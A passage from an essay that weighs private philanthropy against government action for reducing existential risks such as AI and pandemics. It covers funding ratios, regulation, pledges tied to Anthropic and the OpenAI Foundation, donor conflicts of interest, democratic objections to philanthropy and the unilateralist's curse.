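| Vinca, with the later clean-up | $5M | Up to $38M | Up to 7.6 |
| Fuel bank | $50M | $107M | 2.1 |
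| CEPI, 2017 | $200M | $260M | 1.3 |
| CEPI, 2022 | $300M | Up to $1.2B | Up to 4 |
| CEPI, 2027–2031 | Up to $1.1B | $2.5B, if it meets its target | 2.3 |

Nunn-Lugar looks far better than the rest, and its ratio would be higher still if it counted later spending, since the Carnegie Corporation notes that American funding lasted two decades. But the figure of 100 to 1 depends on leaving things out. With some invented numbers, we can put them back one at a time:

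1. MacArthur was not the only funder. Suppose that Carnegie and others spent another $20 million on the research and meetings that led to the law. The ratio falls from 100 to 20.
2. Congress might have acted anyway. If there was an 80% chance that it would have authorised the same money soon afterwards, the foundations brought in only $100 million on average, and the ratio falls to 4.
3. Foundations also pay for efforts that fail. If three other programmes of the same size achieved nothing, the foundations spent $100 million to bring in $100 million, and the ratio is 1.

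The exact ratio depends on these guesses, but each correction lowers it. The $500 million also came out of the existing defence budget, so the law may not have increased total government spending.

A ratio of 1 could still be a bargain, because the government money paid for work that foundations couldn't do at any price. The money also arrived sooner. Suppose there was a 1% chance each month that somebody would steal a Soviet warhead, and the programme ended that danger. Starting six months earlier would have prevented a nearly 6% risk of theft, even if Congress would eventually have spent the same sum anyway. In that case, a ratio that counts only dollars would put the foundations' contribution at zero.

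Ideally, we would measure crowding in by comparing similar projects with and without a private donor. Removals of uranium from nuclear reactors allow a rough comparison. The IAEA did not ask NTI to help with its next removal, at a site near Tashkent in Uzbekistan, according to RFE/RL (2002). In September 2003 the American government paid to remove 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Romania. This suggests that governments didn't usually need private money. But a State Department official had called Vinca an excellent precedent for 24 similar reactors in 16 countries, so NTI may have made the later removals easier. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Andreoni and Payne had thousands of cases when they studied crowding out among charities, and nobody is likely to find that many cases like these.

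### Money that did not move governments

Famous successes are a misleading guide to the odds, because foundations write histories of the grants that worked and people seldom ask about the others. A fairer test would start with all the grants that aimed to change what governments do. MacArthur's record includes a good example of success and one of failure. During the Big Bet, its later programme to end the production of bomb material, the foundation gave about twice as much to nuclear work each year, adjusted for inflation, as it had given Brookings over five years.

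No agreement to stop production followed. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal that limited Iran's enrichment of uranium, and the foundation could do nothing about it. The Big Bet's grantees may have been just as able as Carter and Perry, but they lacked the favorable political conditions of 1991, when the Soviet government wanted help and an influential senator was already looking for a way to provide it.

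Even a very large donor can fail to keep a government contributing, as happened with Gavi, which supplies vaccines to children in poorer countries. Raising money to fight ordinary diseases should be easier than raising money to prevent extinction. In June 2025 the Gates Foundation co-hosted a fundraising summit for Gavi in Brussels and, according to Gavi, pledged $1.6 billion. But the United States said it would stop giving. The Biden administration had promised at least $1.58 billion a year earlier, so the US withdrawal removed about as much as the foundation pledged.

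Devex's *Gavi pledges fall short about $2.9B as US pulls out* reports pledges of just over $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion. Britain gave more than expected, but the Center for Global Development notes that other donors didn't make up for the lost American money. Britain, the United States, Norway and the Gates Foundation had together provided 65% of Gavi's money since it began.

If the rest of the $9 billion came from governments, the ratio of public money to Gates's pledge was 4.6 to 1. That is much higher than the fuel bank's ratio, even though the round missed its target by almost a quarter. The ratio is high because governments were already Gavi's main funders, so it is very weak evidence of what Gates's money changed.

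### Powers that are not for sale

Even at Vinca, where private money broke the deadlock, NTI could not have moved the uranium alone. A charity that tried to buy bomb material and fly it across Europe by itself would have been hard to tell from a smuggler. Yugoslavia and Serbia supplied 1,200 armed guards, rooftop snipers and two decoy convoys, and IAEA inspectors checked and sealed the containers. The State Department's fund could lawfully operate in Yugoslavia despite American sanctions.

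The difference isn't mainly one of money:

| Power | What governments can do with it | The closest thing a donor can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Bind themselves to limits on a weapon or technology | Unofficial talks and a draft text |
| Inspections | Enter a site whose owner would rather keep them out | Tests that the owner agrees to, or a study of satellite photographs |
| Licences | Forbid work until the safeguards are good enough | A published standard that companies may ignore |
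| Penalties | Fine a company or imprison its managers | Bad publicity |

Bad publicity is sometimes enough to make a company act. A company that sells to hospitals, for example, may fix a dangerous product as soon as a respected charity exposes it. But this works best on companies that care about their reputation, and the most reckless ones may not.

Governments have started to use these powers on AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which is close to the total that donors expect to give for AI safety in 2026.

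Suppose that this company could save €20 million by skipping safety tests, with a 10% chance that the Commission would catch it and impose the maximum fine. The expected fine would be €150 million, so the company should run the tests. If the chance were only 1%, the expected fine would be €15 million, and skipping the tests would save money on average. The law therefore depends on officials who can recognise a bad test, and there aren't many of them.

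Illinois will make audits compulsory for large AI developers from 2028. METR's investigators needed an invitation from OpenAI, but a company can't simply decline an audit that the law requires. The 2028 start date is a weakness because AI is developing quickly and Congress could override the law before then.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms resemble what Illinois will require, and they could take effect sooner. But the accord has no legal force, so if a company dismisses an auditor who finds something embarrassing, nobody can fine it for breaking the accord. A rich foundation could have negotiated much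 the same promises, although the companies might have found a foundation easier to refuse than a president.

Governments may not use the powers they have, which limits what a donor can expect from bringing them in. A grant can pay for a study that shows why an inspection is necessary, but the government may agree with the study and still prefer a voluntary accord.

### Making developers pay

Unlike grants and public programmes, regulation can also make the companies that create a risk pay to reduce it. Suppose a law required ten AI developers to spend $50 million each on safety tests and better security every year. That would be $500 million of mitigation a year, more than five times the combined budgets of the British and American AI testing bodies. The government would pay only to write and enforce the rules.

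Companies can pay for the enforcement too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, gets most of its budget from fees it charges the companies it regulates. An AI agency could do the same, so Congress would need to provide little money for it each year.

Public budgets therefore understate what governments can do about AI and other technologies. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer mostly by making manufacturers replace the chemicals that were destroying it. The manufacturers and their customers bore much of the cost, which would not appear in government spending on the ozone layer.

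Making those who create a risk pay for protection only works when somebody identifiable is creating it. A government can charge an AI developer for safety tests, but no company causes asteroid impacts, so there is none to charge for a telescope to detect asteroids. Regulating a company is also difficult when its country doesn't want the rule. And a law can only require methods that exist. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI system under control, developers ordered to do so will either file paperwork that doesn't make the system safer or stop the work, though stopping may be the right result.

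Donors can help by paying for safety methods before governments require them, such as the checks that DNA companies run on their orders. In 2024 NTI launched an organisation that offers companies free software for running these checks. This removes much of the cost, but companies can still choose not to run them. A law could make the checks compulsory, and it would be easier to pass because legislators could see that the software works and is free.

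## Money from AI companies and the independence of what it funds

Donors expected to give about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026. People and organisations that own shares in AI companies could give many times as much, which would help private money pass the test of amount. But their wealth comes from the technology they want to make safe, which makes the test of independence harder to pass.

The largest new fortunes come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the company and its founders sold more than $107 billion of shares, including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft. The price of $83 a share valued Anthropic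 at around $1.5 trillion.

According to KSL, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe roughly estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. That is 20 times the expected total funding for AI safety, so the field's funding would double if it received 5% of the new money. But people don't always give what they intend to, and their shares can lose value.

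### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion worth at the offering price. Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* values the shares they still held after the offering at $138.9 billion, 80% of which is about $111 billion, close to the first figure.

Employees have also promised gifts, which the company matches. It contributes three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee gives, or one if the employee's job offer came on or after May 17, 2024. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees may have promised about $23 billion and that the company's match could be about $53 billion. At the offering price, which is lower than the one TechCrunch used, the two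 sums total about $66 billion.

In October 2026 the company also announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of its shares. That is almost 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at the offering price.

These promises total roughly $250 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that Anthropic estimates about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, which would be about $300 billion. The difference may be partly rounding and partly gifts people have already completed.

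The donors have not reserved any particular share of this money for existential risk. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a gift does the most good. Its causes also include malaria, poverty and animal welfare. At least one of the founders planned to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children. If a tenth of the $250 billion went to AI safety, it would pay for more than 13 years of AI safety work at the 2026 rate.

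### How a promise becomes work

An engineer might pledge 10,000 shares, then transfer them to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she can recommend grants later. The charity then grants money to a biosecurity laboratory, which spends it on hiring a virologist. Only the virologist's work protects anybody, and it may not begin until years after the transfer, because American law sets no deadline for paying money out of a donor-advised fund.

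The table follows the largest promises through these stages, with Anthropic's shares valued at $83 unless it says otherwise.

| Source | Promised | Transferred | Granted or committed to a purpose | Known to be for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B | Total unknown | Total unknown | No fixed amount |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | $66B | $2B of matching shares in October 2026, plus the gifts they matched | Total unknown | No fixed amount |
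| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $71B | About 850 million shares, to a company that Anthropic owns | $200M to study AI's effects on workers | None of the $200M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25B | It already owns its stake in OpenAI, worth about $130B in October 2025 | $40.5M to community groups in 2025, and more than $130M for AI resilience in preparation in June 2026 | $17.2M to SecureBio for detecting new pathogens, and part of the rest |

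SecureBio's grant is about one sixteen-thousandth of the total that donors have promised. This is weak evidence of how the donors will eventually behave, because most of them can't move their shares yet. But it is a good reason not to count the promises as funding.

The matching shares in the second row are the best evidence that some of the money is real. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reported from the prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares its employees gave away in August. It paid with about 28 million non-voting shares in October. The employees themselves gave between about 9 million shares, if all of them qualified for the three-to-one match, and 28 million, if none did. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter it recorded the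 expense, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Without the matching, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

The engineer can't take her shares back once they are in a donor-advised fund, but she might break a promise to give more, so TechCrunch's estimate depends on employees doing what they said. The founders' promise is probably hard to enforce. American courts sometimes hold a donor to a pledge, especially if a charity has already spent money because of it, but no particular charity can sue over a promise to give to good causes in general. The historian Benjamin Soskis, who studied Nunn-Lugar, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

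The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, according to UA.News, but Anthropic still controls them. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company planned the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company so that the fund could pay people directly as well as give to charities. An American private foundation has to publish its grants and pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would be about $3.5 billion for a foundation with $71 billion. The fund doesn't have to do either. When Anthropic announced the fund, it hadn't yet said who could receive money or when.

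UA.News calls the $200 million for research on workers the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic had promised that sum before it announced the fund, so it may not be new money. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. It therefore can't use the fund to fight regulation, or to pay anyone to lobby for it.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When the OpenAI Foundation received its 26% stake in OpenAI in October 2025, it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two or when it would finish giving it. The $25 billion was about a fifth of the stake's value at the time.

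In December 2025 the foundation made its first large round of grants, giving $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits, none of it for existential risk. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes. Manifund expects it to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026. At that rate it would take a century to give away $25 billion, though the foundation will presumably speed up.

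The OpenAI Foundation now lists three programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Its announcements in September 2026 covered health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology. These may be excellent grants, but they should not count as money for protection against extinction. Even the resilience programme aims to increase AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks.

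That month the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, and he could help the foundation choose projects that people with a business background would miss.

### When the shares can move

Insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for some time after a company goes public. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The restrictions cover gifts as well as sales, so many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

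The founders have to wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they can transfer up to 29% of their shares from about mid-May 2027, and the rest from about mid-November. The first 29% would be worth about $40 billion at the offering price. The delay could be harmful if advanced AI arrives as soon as Coefficient Giving thinks it might.

The founders would also need grantmakers to choose the projects. If they gave away 4% of their $112 billion each year, or about $4.5 billion, they would need 150 new grantmakers at Luke Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million in grants for each one. That is more than three times as many people as Coefficient Giving has on its AI grant teams.

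### What a fall in the share price does to a pledge

Anthropic's share price moved a lot in its first two weeks. The shares first traded at $111.50 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*) and closed at $81.91 three trading days later (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They hit their lowest price the next day (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*), but had recovered to close at $121.04 by December 3 (finanzen.at, *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week*, 2026).

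| | Share price | Founders' 80% | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $83.00 | $112B | $71B |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $150B | $95B |
| Lowest price, November 25 | $73.85 | $100B | $63B |
| Close, December 3 | $121.04 | $163B | $103B |

The value of the founders' pledge fell by about $50 billion between the first trade and the lowest price, which is 27 times what all donors expected to give for AI safety in 2026. Eight days after the low, the pledge was worth more than ever. No charity had to cut its budget, because the founders could not have given away most of the shares anyway.

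A charity that expects a gift of shares can get into trouble. Suppose an employee promises 10,000 shares to a safety institute, and the company agrees to add 30,000.

1. At $83 a share, the institute expects $3.32 million and hires staff on that basis.
2. The price falls by 30%, to $58.10, before the shares arrive.
3. The gift is now worth $2.32 million, so the institute is $1 million short.
4. To make up the difference, the donors would have to give about 57,000 shares instead of 40,000.

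Matching makes the shortfall four times as large, because the company matches shares, not dollars. The example is plausible, since investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May 2026. The same fall would cut the value of the founders' promise from $112 billion to about $78 billion. The institute can protect itself by selling the shares as soon as it gets them and waiting until then to hire.

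When Anthropic's share price rises, the Public Benefit Fund's shares become more valuable. The board can also choose to give the fund another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. According to UA.News, the price reached $122.18 on December 3, and the first of these grants becomes possible at about $124.50. At that threshold, the extra shares would be worth about $42 billion. If the price falls, the fund's shares lose value.

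### Safety work that companies do for themselves

AI companies also pay for safety research as part of their business. Anthropic says that this research, its biomedical work and its discounts for non-profits have commercial value as well as public benefits, so it keeps them outside the fund. This distinction is sensible because a company may do less of this work if it loses its commercial value, just as a car maker may run fewer crash tests if buyers stop caring about safety.

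A company's own researchers can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying a model for months before its release. Their work may well be worth more than many grants. But the company decides what they study and publish, and it profits if customers trust its models more. Their budget is therefore not evidence that donors can make up for what governments don't fund.

Some company gifts are partly business and partly charity. In a programme called Claude Corps, Anthropic pays people to work at non-profits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). The cash grants come to at least $4 million. The free use helps the charities but also gets them used to Anthropic's product. Anthropic separately gave $50 million to San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. Neither gift is for work on existential risk.

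### Why the source of the money matters

A donor who owns shares in an AI company gets richer when people build and use more AI. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the trading firm StoneX, pointed out that if companies built data centres more slowly, Anthropic's development would slow and its valuation could fall. A charity funded by such donors could therefore reduce their wealth if it persuaded governments to slow AI down.

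The OpenAI Foundation has an unusually direct form of this problem. It can appoint directors who would delay a dangerous model, a power that no other grantmaker in the field has. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10% from its October 2025 valuation, the foundation would lose $13 billion, about 50 times its expected AI safety grants for 2026. The foundation directors weighing that loss may also sit on the company's board, as nearly all the foundation's directors did when the new structure began.

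OpenAI's rules give some protection against commercial pressure. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that OpenAI's board must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model because of security concerns, so it doesn't always put commercial interests first.

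The people who control Anthropic also have a great deal of power over the Public Benefit Fund, because the company owns it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the seven founders will direct a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on important matters. A separate trust elects most of the board, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

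Outsiders can do little if they think Anthropic has neglected its mission. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of how well such a company serves its stated purpose. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue. A charity that criticised Anthropic and sold its Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest could not.

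The prospectus gives a mixed picture of how Anthropic would choose between safety and growth. It warns of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. But thezvi thinks it plays down the danger, and reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. The prospectus is meant for investors, so it may not reflect everything the founders believe.

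Much of the field's money already had links to AI companies before the share offering. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested, according to the company's announcement. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 72% of the AI safety money that Manifund expects for 2026. These donors also have other wealth, and several were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. Still, a safety group that refused money from anyone who had invested in a leading developer would have to forgo most of what is available.

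### What happened in tobacco and medicine

Research on other industries shows that conclusions tend to favour whoever pays. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

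The effect in medicine is smaller but still clear. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored and other studies of drugs and medical devices. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, so the bias may come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one.

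This evidence applies best when a developer pays for a test of its own model, which METR's funding rules don't allow. It applies less well when an Anthropic engineer gives to a pathogen-detection project, because neither she nor her employer loses anything if the detector works.

The tobacco result also doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have looked for scientists who already agreed with them. Choosing scientists this way can distort a field just as badly, even if nobody lies or threatens to withdraw a grant. For example, a field could have ten AI safety groups, five that want a pause in AI development and five that want to make AI safer while companies keep building it. A donor who sincerely finds the second five more sensible could give each of them $10 million and the others nothing. After a few years, the second five would employ most of the field's researchers,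 and a legislator who asked "the experts" would hear mostly from them.

### How donors can keep their distance

A donor can let somebody else choose the grants. An Anthropic employee might give to a pooled fund whose staff have no shares in any AI company and whose rules stop her from seeing the applications. This prevents her from punishing a particular critic, but the staff know where she works and will want her to give again next year. Many new donors rely on philanthropic advisers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, thinks his relationships with those advisers may matter more than knowing the donors.

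The people involved also know each other well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and helped run it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. He no longer decides Coefficient Giving's grants, but his former colleagues may find it awkward to fund criticism of his new employer. An intermediary therefore works better when its staff come from outside this circle.

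Donors can also give up their shares. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. This removes the personal motive, but if the non-profit has kept the shares, any fall in Anthropic's value will still shrink its funds. Selling them for cash or a mix of other investments would end that dependence, but the non-profit would miss any later gains. A charity that sold at $73.85, for example, would have missed a higher price eight days later.

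The best argument in the donors' favour is that many sincerely worry about AI. Anthropic's founders left a successful company over safety, and they have promised to keep only a fifth of their shares. Donors who believe that AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to want honest criticism, since their wealth would be worthless to them if that happened.

Sincerity doesn't remove the conflict, however, and a large pledge can make it harder to notice. Each founder holds an average of about $19.8 billion in shares and will keep $4 billion of it. If a safety law cut the share price by 30%, he would lose about $1.2 billion of his own money, and the causes he planned to support would lose $4.8 billion. A selfish founder would oppose the law to protect his own money, but a generous one might also oppose it because the lost donations could have bought malaria nets and vaccines.

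Money from sources unrelated to AI companies would help most with work that could harm those companies' interests, such as testing their models or arguing for strict laws. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, started Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Most of the founding members' money is unrelated to today's AI developers. But the planned average of $100 million a year is only about 5% of what donors expected to give for AI safety in 2026, and Humanity AI will divide it among democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security.

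## Whether private donors should decide for everyone

Some critics of philanthropy object to private donors deciding for everyone, even when the donors choose well. Suppose a billionaire with no shares in any AI company gives $1 billion a year for fifty years to prevent extinction. Her funding would be large, lasting and independent, but she would decide without asking anyone whether engineered viruses or AI deserve more attention, and everyone would live with the result.

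The objection is at least a century old. In 1916 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, soon to join the US Supreme Court, told a Senate committee that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

### Reich's defence of foundations

The political scientist Rob Reich, in *Just Giving*, argues that philanthropy fails democracy in many ways but can be redeemed. He complains in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that large foundations are hard to hold accountable. A company that sells bad goods loses customers and a politician who spends badly can lose an election, but nobody can vote out Bill Gates. Grantees seldom criticise a foundation because they want its next grant. American foundations don't have to explain their choices and can last forever. Taxpayers also help pay for philanthropy, since tax breaks for charitable gifts cost the US government more than $50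 billion in 2016.

Reich nevertheless thinks that this lack of accountability can be useful. His "discovery argument" goes roughly like this:

1. A democracy can agree on a goal without knowing how to reach it, so somebody has to try different methods.
2. Politicians and companies avoid experiments that may fail or take decades to pay off, because they need votes or profits sooner.
3. Foundations need neither, so they can be patient and take risks.
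4. Different foundations will try different methods.
5. Governments can adopt the methods that work, and voters then have control over them.

His favourite example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Carnegie usually required each town to contribute about 10% a year. When his programme ended, people valued the libraries enough to make their towns pay the full cost.

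Existential risk fits the first two premises well. Most people want humanity to survive, even if they disagree about what to give up for it, and American voters have not rewarded presidents for preparing for disasters. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a response to Reich, notes that the argument is stronger when legislatures think mostly about the present.

Foundations often don't use the freedom described in the third premise. The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave nuclear security about six years after making it a Big Bet, and Good Ventures dropped several causes partly to protect its reputation. Reich warned in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that a foundation concerned with its reputation will be less willing to fail. Asked whether foundations deliver discovery, he answered, "I don't know". AI safety is one of the better cases, since a few donors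 paid for it years before governments did.

The fourth premise is weak here, because one grantmaker supplies most of the money for AI safety. Reich isn't very worried about the size of foundations. He points out that the Gates Foundation gives about $3 billion a year, while American governments spend more than $600 billion on schools. But in AI safety, donors far outspend the British and American testing bodies.

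Getting governments to adopt this work is even harder. A town could see people borrowing books, but a programme to prevent extinction succeeds if extinction does not happen, and it probably would not happen this year even without the programme. Voters therefore have few visible results to ask for. Parts of the work can still pass what Reich calls an audition. SecureBio can show whether its system finds a new virus within three days, and government institutes have adopted AI tests that donors paid for. Larger programmes may fail the audition even when the need is obvious, as when Congress refused to fund two pandemic plans during COVID-19.

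Reich also expects failed experiments to end and society to learn a little from them. That expectation is reasonable for a reading programme, but a failed experiment with a dangerous virus could kill people who never agreed to it.

Reich would limit foundations to about 100 years, require them to have at least $10 million or $50 million, and encourage them to publish their long-term plans for experts to review. These reforms wouldn't reach every large donor. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, for example, is a limited liability company, a form he criticises donors for using to avoid disclosure.

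### Control and paternalism

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* that philanthropy gives the rich too much influence over public life. In an interview published by the Prindle Institute for Ethics (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she describes two harms a gift can do even when it helps people.

The first is a loss of democratic control. The Gates Foundation offered to help American states apply for federal education grants if their plans matched its own priorities. Nobody took a bribe and the children may have benefited, but a rich donor's preferences shaped public schools. Warren Buffett's conditional gift for a nuclear fuel bank gave him similar influence over governments, but they could refuse the gift, so they had more say than they would have had over a purely private project.

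The second harm she identifies is paternalism, which means trying to influence people for their own good because you think they are worse at deciding than you are. Putting a virus detector in a sewage works is hardly paternalistic, but it might be paternalistic for a donor to pay clinics in a poor country to look for engineered viruses when the doctors there are asking for help with measles. Saunders-Hastings worries that foreign gifts can make public services answer to donors abroad instead of to the people who use them.

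She doesn't want governments to take over everything, because many of them also ignore people's interests. One of her proposals is to allow tax deductions only for gifts that recipients can spend freely. MacArthur's last flexible grants to ten nuclear groups would meet that standard, but MacArthur still chose the ten groups, so part of the objection remains.

She has also suggested public grants awarded by a jury of citizens or by lottery. Reich replied that politicians can interfere with public grants, and pointed to a Senate vote to end nearly all National Science Foundation funding for political science. He added that foundations can experiment at lower cost to the public because most of their money is private.

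### Whose future the money protects

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a more specific complaint about existential risk research. They say that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs:

- Technology should let people become, or create, beings with much better lives.
- The best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.
- The far future can matter more than the present.

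Under one influential definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories in which an action's results determine whether it is right.

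Rich people supply much of the field's money and often advise its organisations. In an earlier version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up Open Philanthropy's grants to December 2021: $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and a little over $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. About 59% went to AI, though some of those grants had little to do with extinction. An equally large donor who feared viruses most would have built a different field. Nobody else had much chance to overrule Open Philanthropy's choice, although AI's rapid progress since 2021 suggests it was a good one.

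Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the danger that a remedy will do more harm than good. A donor who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake might support worldwide surveillance that most living people would hate. The donor's philosophy makes little difference for many other projects, because someone who cares only about people alive today also has good reason to want, for example, a virus detector.

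They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from theories about why it would be bad, using a wider range of methods, and letting the public judge the options. Public judgment would be hard to do well, because Schubert and colleagues found that people's views on extinction depend heavily on how the question is asked. A citizens' panel that questioned experts for several weeks might give steadier answers, but whoever chose the experts would have a lot of influence.

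### When the most optimistic donor decides

Donors can cause harm even if they are well informed and care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any one of several people can take a step alone, it will happen as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

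Suppose a biologist wants money to collect unknown viruses from bats and publish their genomes. This could help vaccine makers, but also a terrorist. Suppose the project would do more harm than good and kill 1,000 people on average, and that each foundation has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If N foundations judge independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^N.

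| Foundations | Chance it goes ahead if any one can fund it | Average deaths | Chance it goes ahead if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 410 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 650 | 0.01% |

Although each foundation is right 90% of the time, the harmful project will probably go ahead if any of the ten can fund it alone. But if all ten trust the same adviser, and so make the same mistakes, the chance that it goes ahead is 10% whether they act alone or vote. A field with one dominant grantmaker is therefore less prone to the curse, but has less protection when that grantmaker is wrong.

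Having more donors with different views makes it more likely that good projects most donors misunderstand will get funded, but also that harmful ones will. The common claim that it makes private funding safer is therefore only partly true. Suppose each of five foundations has only a 20% chance of seeing that an unusual project is worthwhile. If any one of them can fund it, it has a 67% chance of being funded, compared with 6% if a majority must agree. AI safety in 2015 was probably like this.

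It makes sense to let donors act alone when failure would only waste their money, as with an AI test that turns out to be useless. It also makes sense to expect them to consult others when failure could hurt people, as with publishing a virus genome, which nobody can withdraw once people have copied it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should share their evidence, hold a vote or follow existing laws. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and did so until a conference at Asilomar, California, settled on safety guidelines the following year. When people can't consult each other, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of their models, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if the project looks at all beneficial, but if four people are able to act, each should go ahead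 only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will already be more cautious.

A vote among donors would still leave out nearly everybody. Bostrom and colleagues describe three people who could each start a project. Two favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be better to count the views of everyone affected, which for existential risk would mean the whole world.

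They also admit that history doesn't clearly support holding people back, because a lot of important progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. But humanity survived the mistakes of past mavericks, so their record is a poor guide to projects that could kill everyone.

### The cost of waiting for permission

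Donors can reply that inaction also harms people. Suppose a virus detector would prevent a pandemic that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. Holding a two-year public consultation before building it would lead to 200,000 deaths on average. This reply is much weaker for the bat virus project, because delaying that project would save lives. The reply also doesn't justify keeping donors in charge, since a government could take over the detector once it works.

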